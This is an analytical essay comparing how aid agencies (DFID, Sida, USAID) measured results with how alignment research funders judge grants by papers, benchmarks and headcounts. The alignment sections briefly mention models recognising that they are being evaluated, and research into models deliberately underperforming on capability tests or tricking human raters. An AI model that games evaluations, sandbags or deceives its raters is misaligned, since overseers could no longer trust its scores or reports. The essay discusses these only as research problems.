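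Mitchell defended all this on openly political grounds. He said Britain would never sustain the 0.7% commitment, or persuade other countries to match it, unless it could show results.

Michael Howard, a previous Conservative leader, put the aid commitment into party policy, and David Cameron kept it, before Mitchell introduced any of his reforms. That order of events is awkward for Mitchell's argument. Valters and Whitty, drawing on the work of Emma Mawdsley, suggest that Cameron wanted to improve his party's image, placate the aid charities, preserve British influence abroad, and use aid for British security and economic interests. He could have had all of these aims without measuring the results of aid.

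But Mitchell was talking about keeping the promise, which is harder than making it. In 2015, five years into austerity, Parliament wrote the 0.7% target into law with support from the main parties. The headline numbers plausibly helped Conservative members defend an unpopular budget to their voters. Valters and Whitty's interviews show that ministers believed this, but not how many members would have voted differently without the numbers.

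There is less evidence that reporting results won over the public. Support for aid had fallen during the financial crisis. In 2016 Bond, a network of British development organisations, reported that support was still in steady decline and that over half of the public thought aid was wasted. More than 200,000 people signed a *Daily Mail* petition against the spending target. Support might have fallen further without the reported totals, but it had not recovered after six years of them.

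#### What the headlines cost

Country offices that compete for money by promising results have a reason to overpromise, and the watchdog ICAI found signs that they had done so. One official told Valters and Whitty that the bidding had encouraged an "optimism bias" because everyone wanted a bigger budget.

Eyben also reports that aid workers told one another about the distortions over coffee and beer, but were afraid to describe them in public. They thought a sceptical press might use their stories against aid in general, or that they might lose their jobs. So the public heard mostly good news, and DFID heard less than it should have about the effects of its own rules. She also notes that DFID softened its claim to be "securing" schooling for 11 million children, saying in a later report that it was "supporting" children to go to primary school. She thinks criticism from the Big Push Forward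 may have been one reason.

The totals were little help in the scandal of 2013, when it emerged that a DFID trade programme in southern Africa had paid the government of Zimbabwe, against British policy. Justine Greening, who had succeeded Mitchell, needed to be seen to act, and she backed a review of DFID's procedures that staff had already started. The review replaced more than 200 compliance tasks with 37 rules. In this case political pressure helped officials cut paperwork, but it also pushed them to keep tight control over risk.

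Valters and Whitty want politicians to be more honest with the public about why some aid fails and why some of its results are hard to show. When they presented their findings in Stockholm in 2018, they summed up the advice as "complexity, honesty, modesty". This is good advice for anyone who wants to improve aid, but they offer no evidence that voters reward politicians who follow it. A minister facing criticism in the *Daily Mail* may reasonably want that evidence.

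### Four launches at Sida

Sweden has a longer record. Vähämäki (2018), who had worked for both Sida and the foreign ministry, studied four attempts by Sida to collect and summarise the results of all its projects, on top of its ordinary reporting, in *The Rise and Fall of ‘Results Initiatives’ in Swedish Development Aid*. *The politics of the results agenda in Sweden* (Vähämäki, 2018) names the four initiatives.

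| Launch | Name | Why Sida acted | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Programme for results valuation | Mainly its own choice | None |
| 1981 | Project–Programme Follow-Up | Mainly its own choice | Two catalogues, in 1984 and 1987 |
| 1998 | Sida Rating System | Mainly its own choice | None |
| 2012 | Results Summary | Outside demands it had to meet | None |

Each one went much the same way. Outsiders began to say that nobody knew what aid achieved and that Sida's staff cared more about spending money than about results. Sida announced a new system, and the questioning died down. The staff who designed the forms often knew from experience that the forms would cause trouble, but they still added extra requirements, which Vähämäki calls "extra everything" toppings, probably so that nobody could later accuse them of leaving something out.

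Then officials had to fill in the forms. They argued over what a result was, asked who would read the answers, and complained that the exercise took time away from their partners. Some put it off as long as they could. Once the designers had compiled the information, managers usually decided it was too poor to show anyone outside the agency. Sida would revise the forms, rename the system or find it a new purpose, and after three to ten years it would let the system lapse.

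Vähämäki thinks fear explains much of this behaviour. Sida launched the initiatives because it feared losing its legitimacy, and later held back the results because it feared how people would use them. The fear was strongest around the 2012 initiative, which followed a 2011 crisis that affected all the agency's staff. That initiative was compulsory, and its forms had more extra items than any earlier ones.

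By her account, Sida never used the collected results in an agency-wide decision and officially published them only in the two catalogues. Yet the government kept funding it throughout, and public support for aid had risen continuously since the 1970s. She concludes that the results Sida disclosed can't have won it this support, and that it benefited instead from being seen to look for results.

This account persuasively explains why Sida kept repeating an exercise that did not meet its own aims, but it is weaker evidence that the launches helped Sida politically. Sida launched the initiatives when criticism was at its peak, and such criticism often subsides whatever an agency does. The government also funded Sida in the years between initiatives, when interest had shifted to qualitative evaluation or to trust. A better test would compare what followed the launches with what followed similar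 bursts of criticism that Sida answered in some other way.

The Swedish record counts against the strongest claim for results reporting, that a democracy won't support aid without it. Swedes supported aid in growing numbers for more than forty years, though their aid agency didn't publish most of its totals.

#### The next peak

Vähämäki predicted that the next initiative would come between 2022 and 2026. This was a rough guess, because the gaps between the earlier ones had been 10, 17 and 14 years. She and Númi Östlund later titled their chapter on past attempts to measure results "Dags igen?" ("Time again?"). It appeared in *Att förändra världen* (2022), an anthology from EBA, the Swedish government's committee for evaluating aid.

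The Swedish government that took office that autumn dropped the country's long-standing goal of spending 1% of national income on aid. It set a fixed budget of 56 billion kronor a year for 2023 to 2025, and 53 billion from 2026. Its reform agenda of December 2023 promised more effective and transparent aid. The demand for effectiveness had returned roughly when Vähämäki expected. In the earlier rounds, Sida's promises of results had helped it keep its money, but this time ministers asked for results while cutting the budget.

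### The closure of DFID and USAID

Boris Johnson announced on 16 June 2020 that DFID would merge with the Foreign Office, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office opened that September. He told Parliament that people had treated British aid as a "giant cashpoint in the sky", handing out money without regard to British interests. That objection would have applied even if DFID's results, such as the number of children it educated, had been excellent.

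In November 2020, a few months after the department closed, the finance minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that aid would be cut from the 0.7% target to 0.5% the following year because of the cost of the pandemic. The 2015 law didn't prevent the cut, because it lets a government miss the target if it explains why to Parliament. In July 2021 the House of Commons voted by 333 to 298 for financial conditions that made an early return to 0.7% unlikely. In February 2025 a Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to fund more defence spending.

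The merged department kept much of DFID's system for individual projects, including results frameworks and scored annual reviews. But Jenny Chapman, the development minister, said in 2025 that Britain should move from providing services to helping countries strengthen their own systems, as Natsios had been urging since 2010. This change of emphasis came with a shrinking budget, so it does not prove that voters or treasuries will pay more for institution building if agencies stop counting results.

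#### Washington, 2025

In the executive order that paused American aid on 20 January 2025, President Trump said the aid bureaucracy was out of line with American interests and, in many cases, hostile to American values. On 10 March, after a six-week review, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, about 5,200 contracts. The review was too short for anyone to have evaluated that many programmes. Rubio said the cancelled contracts had not served, and in some cases had harmed, the country's core national interests.

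Rubio also repeated the older complaint on 1 July, when the State Department took over what was left of USAID's work. He wrote that the agency had little to show for its spending since the end of the Cold War. The 1993 results law, the first place among 24 agencies, and the 1,100 standard indicators all date from that period. Either he hadn't seen the reported results or he didn't think they counted. Most of them recorded what projects had delivered, while he was asking whether countries had become more stable and friendlier to the United States. That is close to the political standard Natsios had proposed for aid in places such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

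On 10 February 2025 Paul Martin, USAID's inspector general, reported that the freeze and the loss of staff had made it hard to keep track of $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid. The White House dismissed him the next day without giving a reason, although his office went on publishing reports. USAID's public library of evaluations, the Development Experience Clearinghouse, also went offline. Outside groups had copied many of the documents, but officials and researchers could no longer rely on the agency to keep its own record of what had worked. Within weeks, the administration had pushed aside both USAID and the counter-bureaucracy that Natsios had portrayed as powerful and harmful to the agency.

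Natsios defended his old agency in interviews that February, describing himself as a conservative Republican and USAID as the most pro-market aid agency in the world. He was appealing to his own party's values, which probably had a better chance of persuading the administration than more data on outputs.

#### What the State Department measures now

The State Department set out its plans for health aid in the *America First Global Health Strategy* of September 2025. The department plans to sign agreements with individual governments that require them to put in more of their own money and make later American payments depend on agreed benchmarks. Such agreements, including Kenya's, are guiding its health aid in 2026. Under the strategy, the case for health aid depends on whether it makes America safer, stronger and more prosperous.

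So the demand for numbers outlasted the agency that had done so much to meet it. In the strategy, the department calculated that only about 40% of American health aid was paying for supplies and frontline health workers, and it treated much of the rest, including technical assistance, as overhead to be reduced. Some of it surely was overhead. But this would have particularly worried Natsios, because the same category includes advisers who help health offices learn to manage their own budgets, and a target for reducing it could eliminate their work as well as waste.

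The benchmarks could also have the opposite effect. These agreements require governments to take over costs and staff, so both sides have a reason to care whether a health ministry can run its own clinics. The result will depend on whether the department pays for the help those ministries need and checks how well the services run after the handover.

### What changes people's minds

None of the three histories shows whether people would think differently about aid if they knew more about its results. Experiments can get closer to an answer because researchers can give the information to some people and not to others.

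Dean Karlan, later USAID's chief economist, and Daniel Wood tested the idea on donors to Freedom from Hunger, an American charity. For *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), they sent some past donors a fundraising letter with an emotional story about one woman the charity had helped. Others received a similar story and a passage on scientific evidence that the charity's programmes worked. On average, the evidence made no difference to donations. People who had previously given larger sums gave more when they saw it, and people who had given small sums gave less.

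This suggests that evidence persuades some supporters and puts off others. Perhaps small donors give because a story moves them, and a paragraph about research weakens the story's effect. But these donors had already chosen to give to the charity, whereas taxpayers haven't chosen to fund aid and many start out suspicious of it. Taxpayers might respond more to evidence, or they might not believe it.

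Information about cost has had clearer effects. Thomas Scotto and colleagues, in *We Spend How Much?* (2017), ran survey experiments in Britain and the United States, where people commonly overestimate what their governments spend on aid. Participants who were told what share of the budget goes to aid were less likely to want cuts. A minister worried about public opinion might therefore do better to correct that mistake, which requires no quarterly reports from clinics, than to announce another total of children vaccinated.

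Bond's British surveys, which Valters and Whitty cite, found that moral arguments were among the strongest reasons people gave for supporting aid, and that national-interest arguments did less well. British governments nevertheless relied more heavily on the national interest after 2015, possibly with their own members of parliament or the newspapers in mind.

Even popular aid programmes can be cut. Most Americans in the Voice of the People survey wanted to maintain or increase health aid, yet payments for it fell sharply the same year. Most voters don't choose a president over foreign aid, so a government that dislikes an aid agency can close it without losing many votes. A better experiment would give the same kinds of information to legislators and their staff, who decide the budgets.

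### Did the numbers buy time?

DFID and USAID led the world in reporting results and no longer exist, while Sida, which published almost nothing from its initiatives, still does. This suggests that reporting results doesn't win political support, but the comparison covers only three agencies, and they differ in much besides their reports. Sweden has had broad agreement about aid for decades, whereas DFID had powerful enemies in the press, and USAID had them in Congress from the start.

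DFID and USAID may also have measured so much because they were in political danger. Atwood adopted the results law more eagerly as the threat from the State Department grew, and British ministers wanted more numbers as the newspapers turned against them. If danger led to measurement, one would expect heavily measured agencies to get into political trouble more often, even if measurement helped them a little. Similarly, people who see a doctor often are sicker than people who don't, but that doesn't mean the doctor made them sick.

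The case that reporting results helped an aid agency hold off political opponents for a time is strongest for DFID between 2010 and 2015. Its budget grew during the harshest public spending cuts in a generation, and a Conservative minister could tell his party what the money was buying. The first lady's support better explains how USAID held off its opponents in the 1990s.

The treatment of PEPFAR in 2025 gives the defenders of measurement some evidence. The HIV programme had reported lives saved and patients treated for two decades. It got an early waiver from the aid freeze. In July, when Congress took back about $8 billion it had already approved for foreign aid, senators, several of whom cited PEPFAR's record, removed a proposed $400 million cut to the programme. Governance programmes, which had much less to count, got no comparable protection.

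PEPFAR also had powerful supporters, and patients who would die without their pills. Supporters could cite its figures when defending it, which may be the most that results can do for an aid programme in politics. The malaria initiative also had good figures but still lost many of its contracts.

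## Alignment research grants judged by papers, benchmarks and headcounts

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Its funders, like aid donors, have trouble measuring the results they care about. They want to prevent harm from systems more capable than today's, and nobody can check whether the research worked until those systems exist. In the meantime, a funder can count the papers its grantees publish and the people who work in the field, and track how AI models score on safety tests.

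Some of the aid critique also applies to alignment grants. Each of these counts can mislead in ways Natsios describes, and a few funders decide what good research is, which is Eyben's complaint about donors. But private alignment funders seem to rely much more on their own judgement than on indicators, and no published study appears to show that grant reporting has distorted alignment research.

### What funders ask for

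Open Philanthropy, a large private grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, described what it wanted from technical researchers in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million over five months. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. To decide on a small grant, the grantmaker would probably need only a fuller plan and budget and a short video call. Single projects would typically last six months to two years, and existing research non-profits could ask for general support.

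This is very different from a logframe. Open Philanthropy shaped the research mainly through its list of 21 topics. It marked eight as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three: designing more transparent AI models, thinking through the risks from powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people. It also admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

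The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks for more through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants to list their five most relevant past outputs and to describe deliverables with a timeline. One of the five criteria called for "clear, tangible outputs". AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they submit reports on agreed milestones. When a project ends, AISI staff check the final report to see whether the team achieved all the agreed outcomes. Most of these requirements resemble those placed on the contractor in the invented health district.

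The fund's other terms are less strict. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI promised that reporting requirements would be proportionate to the size and length of the grant, and expected them to involve monthly calls and some agreed metrics, with no compulsory lab visits. Grantees can deliver papers, code, experiments or prototypes. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. If a team can't finish, AISI may end the funding or ask for some of it back after a formal review, unless the team has a good reason.

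Deadlines may affect theorists more than the forms do, because a mathematician can't sensibly promise a proof in six months, while a team can plan to test ten AI models in that time. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general.

Still, the first awards don't suggest that theorists lost out. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants, from a total of £27 million. The winners work in fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics. One group, led by economists at Yale and MIT, studies how rules and incentives could help people control advanced AI. The awards show what the assessors were willing to fund, but not how monthly milestones will affect the work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the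 institute probably won't run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. They were worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund relied largely on the judgement of people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations rather than on grants. A sister fund for infrastructure asked grantees to complete a short form about their impact after six months, but Tom Barnes wrote that it had no process for evaluating past grants.

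EA Funds replaced its old fund with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its grants by area, size and assessed impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. It expects most grants to produce little or nothing and hopes that occasional large successes will make up for the rest. Giving What We Can, a charity adviser, writes in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not yet evaluated the new fund and will most likely do so in early 2027. It can advise donors to give elsewhere, but it has none of an inspector general's powers.

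Private funders often use numbers to record opinions. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes how one manager studies each application and scores it from −5 to +5 before others add their scores. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that will distribute most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, asks evaluators to rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow. Neither system gives grantees quarterly targets, though a bad evaluator can do a lot of damage under either.

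MATS, a research training fellowship, publishes the headline counts that aid agencies would recognise. Its 12-week summer programme pairs fellows with established researchers. But MATS has said that it wants to choose these mentors based on expert opinion of their research directions. For one winter programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows when MATS expected to accept 80, so that opinion affected what people worked on.

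### Papers

A paper gives other researchers something they can check, criticise and build on. By early 2026, MATS reported that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, which other researchers had cited over 7,400 times. These figures are useful signs that other people read the fellows' work, but they don't show whether the work made any AI system safer or how many of the papers the fellows would have written anyway.

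When publications are counted also matters a lot. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of an unsigned working analysis of the programme's data, gives publication records by cohort.

| Cohort | Fellows tracked | Fellows with at least one publication | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 41.7 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 33.0 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 (70%) | 10.3 |
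| 8.0 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 0.9 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 2.2 |

Fellows in cohort 6.0 had had about two years to publish, compared with about six months for those in 9.0. The analysis therefore warns against comparing the raw rates, and it also calls publication a narrow outcome. A funder who read this table as a measure of quality would wrongly conclude that the programme had collapsed. That would be the same mistake as judging the invented health office after its first year, though here a later count will correct it.

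Some useful work never becomes a public paper. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out what came of the fund's early grants. A large fraction of the grantees had little presence online, so a quick search couldn't distinguish people who had produced nothing from people who hadn't posted their work. His detailed assessments stayed private, though some of the fund's managers found them useful. EA Funds also says that some valuable projects need privacy and that it will include them only in its totals.

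AI is making papers a weaker sign of good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often this would happen, but they show that an agent can do the visible work of a project without answering the question well, and it took people who knew the question to notice. If more teams use such agents, a funder who counts finished manuscripts will learn less from each one.

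Papers also influence who gets the next grant or fellowship. AISI asks for past outputs, and MATS (2026) recommends that the fellowship keep scoring applicants' publication records, because that score is the most consistent predictor of how they do later. Judging applicants this way is reasonable, but it also gives young researchers a reason to write four modest papers rather than work on one hard problem, even if their current funder never asks for a report. This effect is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured how alignment researchers respond.

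### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A safety benchmark might test whether a model tells the truth, refuses to help with a crime or behaves deceptively. A grant can fund the creation of a benchmark, and rising scores on it can look like evidence of progress in the field.

The best-known challenge to this came from Ren and colleagues (2024) in *Safetywashing*. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general capability and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Several correlated closely, so a developer could improve its "safety" results simply by training a more capable model. Other benchmarks didn't, and on some measures more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report this correlation whenever they propose a safety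 benchmark.

The improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer. But a high correlation makes it hard to credit the improvement to a safety grant, just as it was hard to credit the fall in child deaths to the invented health contractor.

A test can have a low correlation with capability and still measure nothing useful. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, covering many subjects besides safety, and found that designers often chose definitions, tasks or scoring methods that undermined the claims people made from the results. For example, a designer who wants to measure "harmlessness" has to decide what counts as harm. A model that refuses every question about chemistry might score well but be useless to a chemistry teacher.

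Safety testers also face a problem that aid agencies don't, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The study didn't show that models used this ability to deceive anyone, but a good score is open to doubt if a model might behave well only during tests.

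Open Philanthropy's call asked for research on these problems, including whether models could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities and whether they could trick human raters into giving them scores they didn't deserve. It also asked for benchmarks for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers had no standard way to compare their methods. The same funder therefore paid for benchmarks and for research into how benchmarks fail. An aid agency could likewise have funded research into whether its own indicators worked.

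The ARM Fund screens out projects that could make dangerous AI look safe, a risk it compares to greenwashing. This requires judging how companies might use a result, and a benchmark score wouldn't help much with that.

### Headcounts

Funders count researchers because for years the field had very few. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. He had put the total at about 400 in 2022. These are rough estimates that depend on which organisations he included and how many of their staff he classed as working on safety.

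Training programmes report a similar figure, the share of their graduates who now work in the field. MATS puts it at about 80%. MATS says in another announcement that the figure covers people who graduated before 2025, which sensibly leaves out those who have had little time to find a job.

The share also depends on who answers. In a 2024 MATS alumni survey, 46% of those asked replied, and 78% of the respondents were working on alignment, so alignment work was confirmed for about 36% of everyone asked. Many of those who didn't reply may have been working on alignment too, but people who had left the field probably had less reason to answer.

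It isn't always obvious whom to count. Three alumni told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities, meaning making systems more powerful. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on the company's pretraining team, and the third was with startups meant to improve safety. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Someone who thinks safety researchers need influence inside AI companies could count all three as successes, while someone who thinks these companies are the main danger might count the two at Anthropic as losses.

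Data from a later MATS survey, with 123 respondents, also need careful reading. Its analysts describe it as an upper bound on the programme's impact, since successful alumni were more likely to take part. One table puts 94% of the 18 respondents from one group in AI safety organisations and 100% in leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap or someone miscoded the answers. According to the commentary, alumni named contacts and a stronger CV more often than better skills, but better skills came first in the table, with 32 mentions compared with 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for professional connections.

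Even an accurate headcount gives every researcher equal weight. A member of the MATS team thought it plausible that the top one to five participants in a cohort accounted for most of its impact. If so, a programme could double its headcount and have almost no extra effect. He also said it was difficult to identify those participants until three to 12 months after the programme ended.

Selecting people by what is easy to score can also miss how well they will do research. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examined a coding test that the fellowship used to select applicants. Scores predicted admission fairly well, but among those admitted they had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three successive cohorts. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so the test may still have kept out weak programmers.

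Expert ratings also have a weakness. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but MATS found that the four scores mostly moved together, as if they all reflected one overall impression. Information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. So expert judgement can't simply replace counting, and a funder who relies on it should probably ask more than one expert.

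Headcounts may also be becoming less useful as a measure. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of fellowships and courses but too few organisations able to hire people and run projects. If that is right, counting graduates measures an input that the field no longer lacks.

### Do the easy problems get too much effort?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on theory, compared much of the field to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He argued that researchers who choose easy problems succeed visibly and attract followers, whether or not those problems must be solved to avert disaster. This is close to Natsios's claim that countable work drives out transformational work, but the process Wentworth describes doesn't require auditors or indicators.

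The AI company Anthropic had given the usual answer a year earlier in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they are studying, so safety researchers need to experiment on powerful models. Experiments can at least show researchers that they are looking in the wrong place, whereas a theorist may spend ten years without finding that out. But Anthropic builds powerful models, so it has an interest in concluding that safety research needs them.

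Open Philanthropy's position was somewhere between the two. It argued in its call that researchers could learn a lot by deliberately producing misbehaviour in today's models and testing ways to catch it. It also thought that many such techniques would fail once systems became much more capable than people, and that more principled theory would then be needed. But only one of its eight favourite topics came from the group it called "trust from first principles".

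This could be the drift Wentworth describes, but it has other explanations. Open Philanthropy thought it prudent to prepare for the chance that AI could automate most knowledge work within a few years, and wanted methods that would work on such systems. It may also have received few convincing proposals for theory. The evaluators' own knowledge probably also influenced the choice, since Open Philanthropy said its list leaned towards what they knew. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in his farewell post that he thought grantmakers rarely know an area deeply without many years of experience in it, and so find it hard to back promising ideas that have low status. His fund tried to address this by relying on people who mostly did other work in the field.

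Evaluators' preference for familiar research is a serious problem, but it is different from obsessive measurement disorder. It would persist even if their employer abolished every indicator. Eyben's critique fits this case better than Natsios's, because she worries about who has the authority to decide what counts as knowledge.

### Two equal grants

Suppose a funder gives two teams £300,000 each for two years. The first team studies whether AI models admit their mistakes. It publishes four papers and a benchmark, and leading models' average score on the benchmark rises from 45% to 80% during the grant. The second team, two mathematicians, wants to prove under what conditions a trained model can't be hiding a goal from its developers. They publish nothing, though they have a long draft that proves one special case and gives a counterexample to a popular approach.

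The testing team ranks higher on all three counts. It produced four papers and one benchmark, while the other team produced neither. It also employed three people, one more than the other team.

Natsios's field evaluation would begin by interviewing the people the work was meant to help, in this case engineers who train models and researchers in related theory. The interviewers would ask about several grants of each kind, including some that failed. No interviewer should have worked with either team or be about to apply to the same funder for money.

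Suppose the interviewers get the answers below.

| What the evaluators ask | Testing team | Theory team |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the work? | Ten groups run the benchmark | Six groups have read the draft |
| What did they do differently? | One changed how it trains its model; nine run the test because reviewers expect it | Two abandoned the approach that the counterexample rules out |
| What would have happened anyway? | Scores rose as fast for developers who had never seen the benchmark | The two groups think they would have lost about a year each |
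| What remains uncertain? | Whether models behave the same way outside the test | Whether the proof extends beyond the special case |

Given these answers, the evaluators would probably rank the theory grant first. But they could easily have heard that five developers had fixed a dangerous fault because of the benchmark and that nobody could follow the draft, in which case the testing team would rank first by either method. A field evaluation covers what other people did with the work, which the number of papers leaves out, and it doesn't favour theory.

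The method is weaker here than it was with the Asian farmers. Six research groups are a small sample, and in a small field they may well be friends or rivals of the people they are judging. The people who would benefit most from the theory may be engineers ten years from now. The interviewers could partly make up for this by asking the mathematicians what they had expected to know by now and what result would persuade them to give up. A team with good answers would be a better bet than one with none, though it might still fail.

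Comparing single grants also hides the value of long shots. Suppose each theory grant has a 1 in 20 chance of producing 60 units of benefit and otherwise produces nothing, while each testing grant reliably produces two units. The theory grant is worth more on average, at three units (60 ÷ 20). But an evaluator who compares the grants in pairs after they end will prefer the testing grant 19 times out of 20.

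A funder could judge all its theory grants together, as EA Funds suggests when it mentions occasional large successes, but this requires many grants. If each grant has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is only 23% with five grants (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with 20. A funder who chose well could therefore have nothing to show for years and look the same as one who chose badly. The 5% figure is invented and nobody knows the real one, so a funder can't use this argument to excuse every failure.

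### How far the comparison with aid holds

Far fewer people stand between an alignment funder and a researcher than between a legislature and a village clinic. Many people who assess alignment grants do similar research, so they can judge a draft themselves. At the Alignment Project, an AISI expert can speak to the grantee every month. Because alignment funders know more about the work than a legislature does, they need indicators less and are more likely to notice a bad one.

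Private funders also have no Congress or inspector general overseeing them. They answer mainly to their donors, who may be few and may know the field. AISI answers to a ministry and has the strictest reporting terms among the funders described here, as Natsios would predict. But it is only one public funder, and its rules may reflect officials' ordinary care with public money more than any belief in counting.

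The clearest sign of a counter-bureaucracy has little to do with measuring results and comes from a private fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, which was housed at a charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism. Parikh wrote that the unusual grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, often created legal or reputational risks for the charity and took up a disproportionate amount of time. Eventually, he found that he was shaping what he would consider to fit the "operational realities" of the charity's fund.

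Natsios described almost the same thing at USAID, where officers avoided small and unfamiliar partners because the rules made them expensive to fund. Parikh thought the charity had made a reasonable trade, but he didn't want to make it himself. His account is good evidence that legal and reputational controls can change what a funder supports. It doesn't support the narrower claim that indicators do so, since he doesn't mention any.

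Having few controls also leaves more room for favouritism. When Parikh announced that the fund's managers would help distribute the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which one of them had started, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader replied that the larger risk was bias in who received the grants, because in such a small field many applicants would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing. He thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Melamed's warning about unchecked discretion in aid applies here too, although nobody in this exchange claimed that a bad grant had been made.

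Publication and career incentives could produce much of the same drift without any reporting to funders. University departments hire partly on papers, AI companies want evidence of technical skill, and fellowship selectors look at both. A researcher who responds to these incentives will choose problems that yield visible results fairly soon. In that case, grant reports would not be the origin of the pattern, and dropping milestones would not end it. Both this explanation and the opposite guess, that milestones make the drift worse, are inferences from how hiring and selection work.

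Aid and alignment research differ most in what anyone can eventually measure. A donor who wants to know whether children are surviving can pay for a household survey and repeat it after the project ends. An alignment funder can test current models, but the systems it worries about most may behave differently, and a serious failure could come too late for anyone to use the lesson. The absence of a disaster wouldn't prove much either, since the systems might have been safe without the research. Natsios had the same difficulty with wars that never broke out. But aid agencies can compare the many countries they work in, whereas researchers would have very little to compare with the first AI system able to escape human control.
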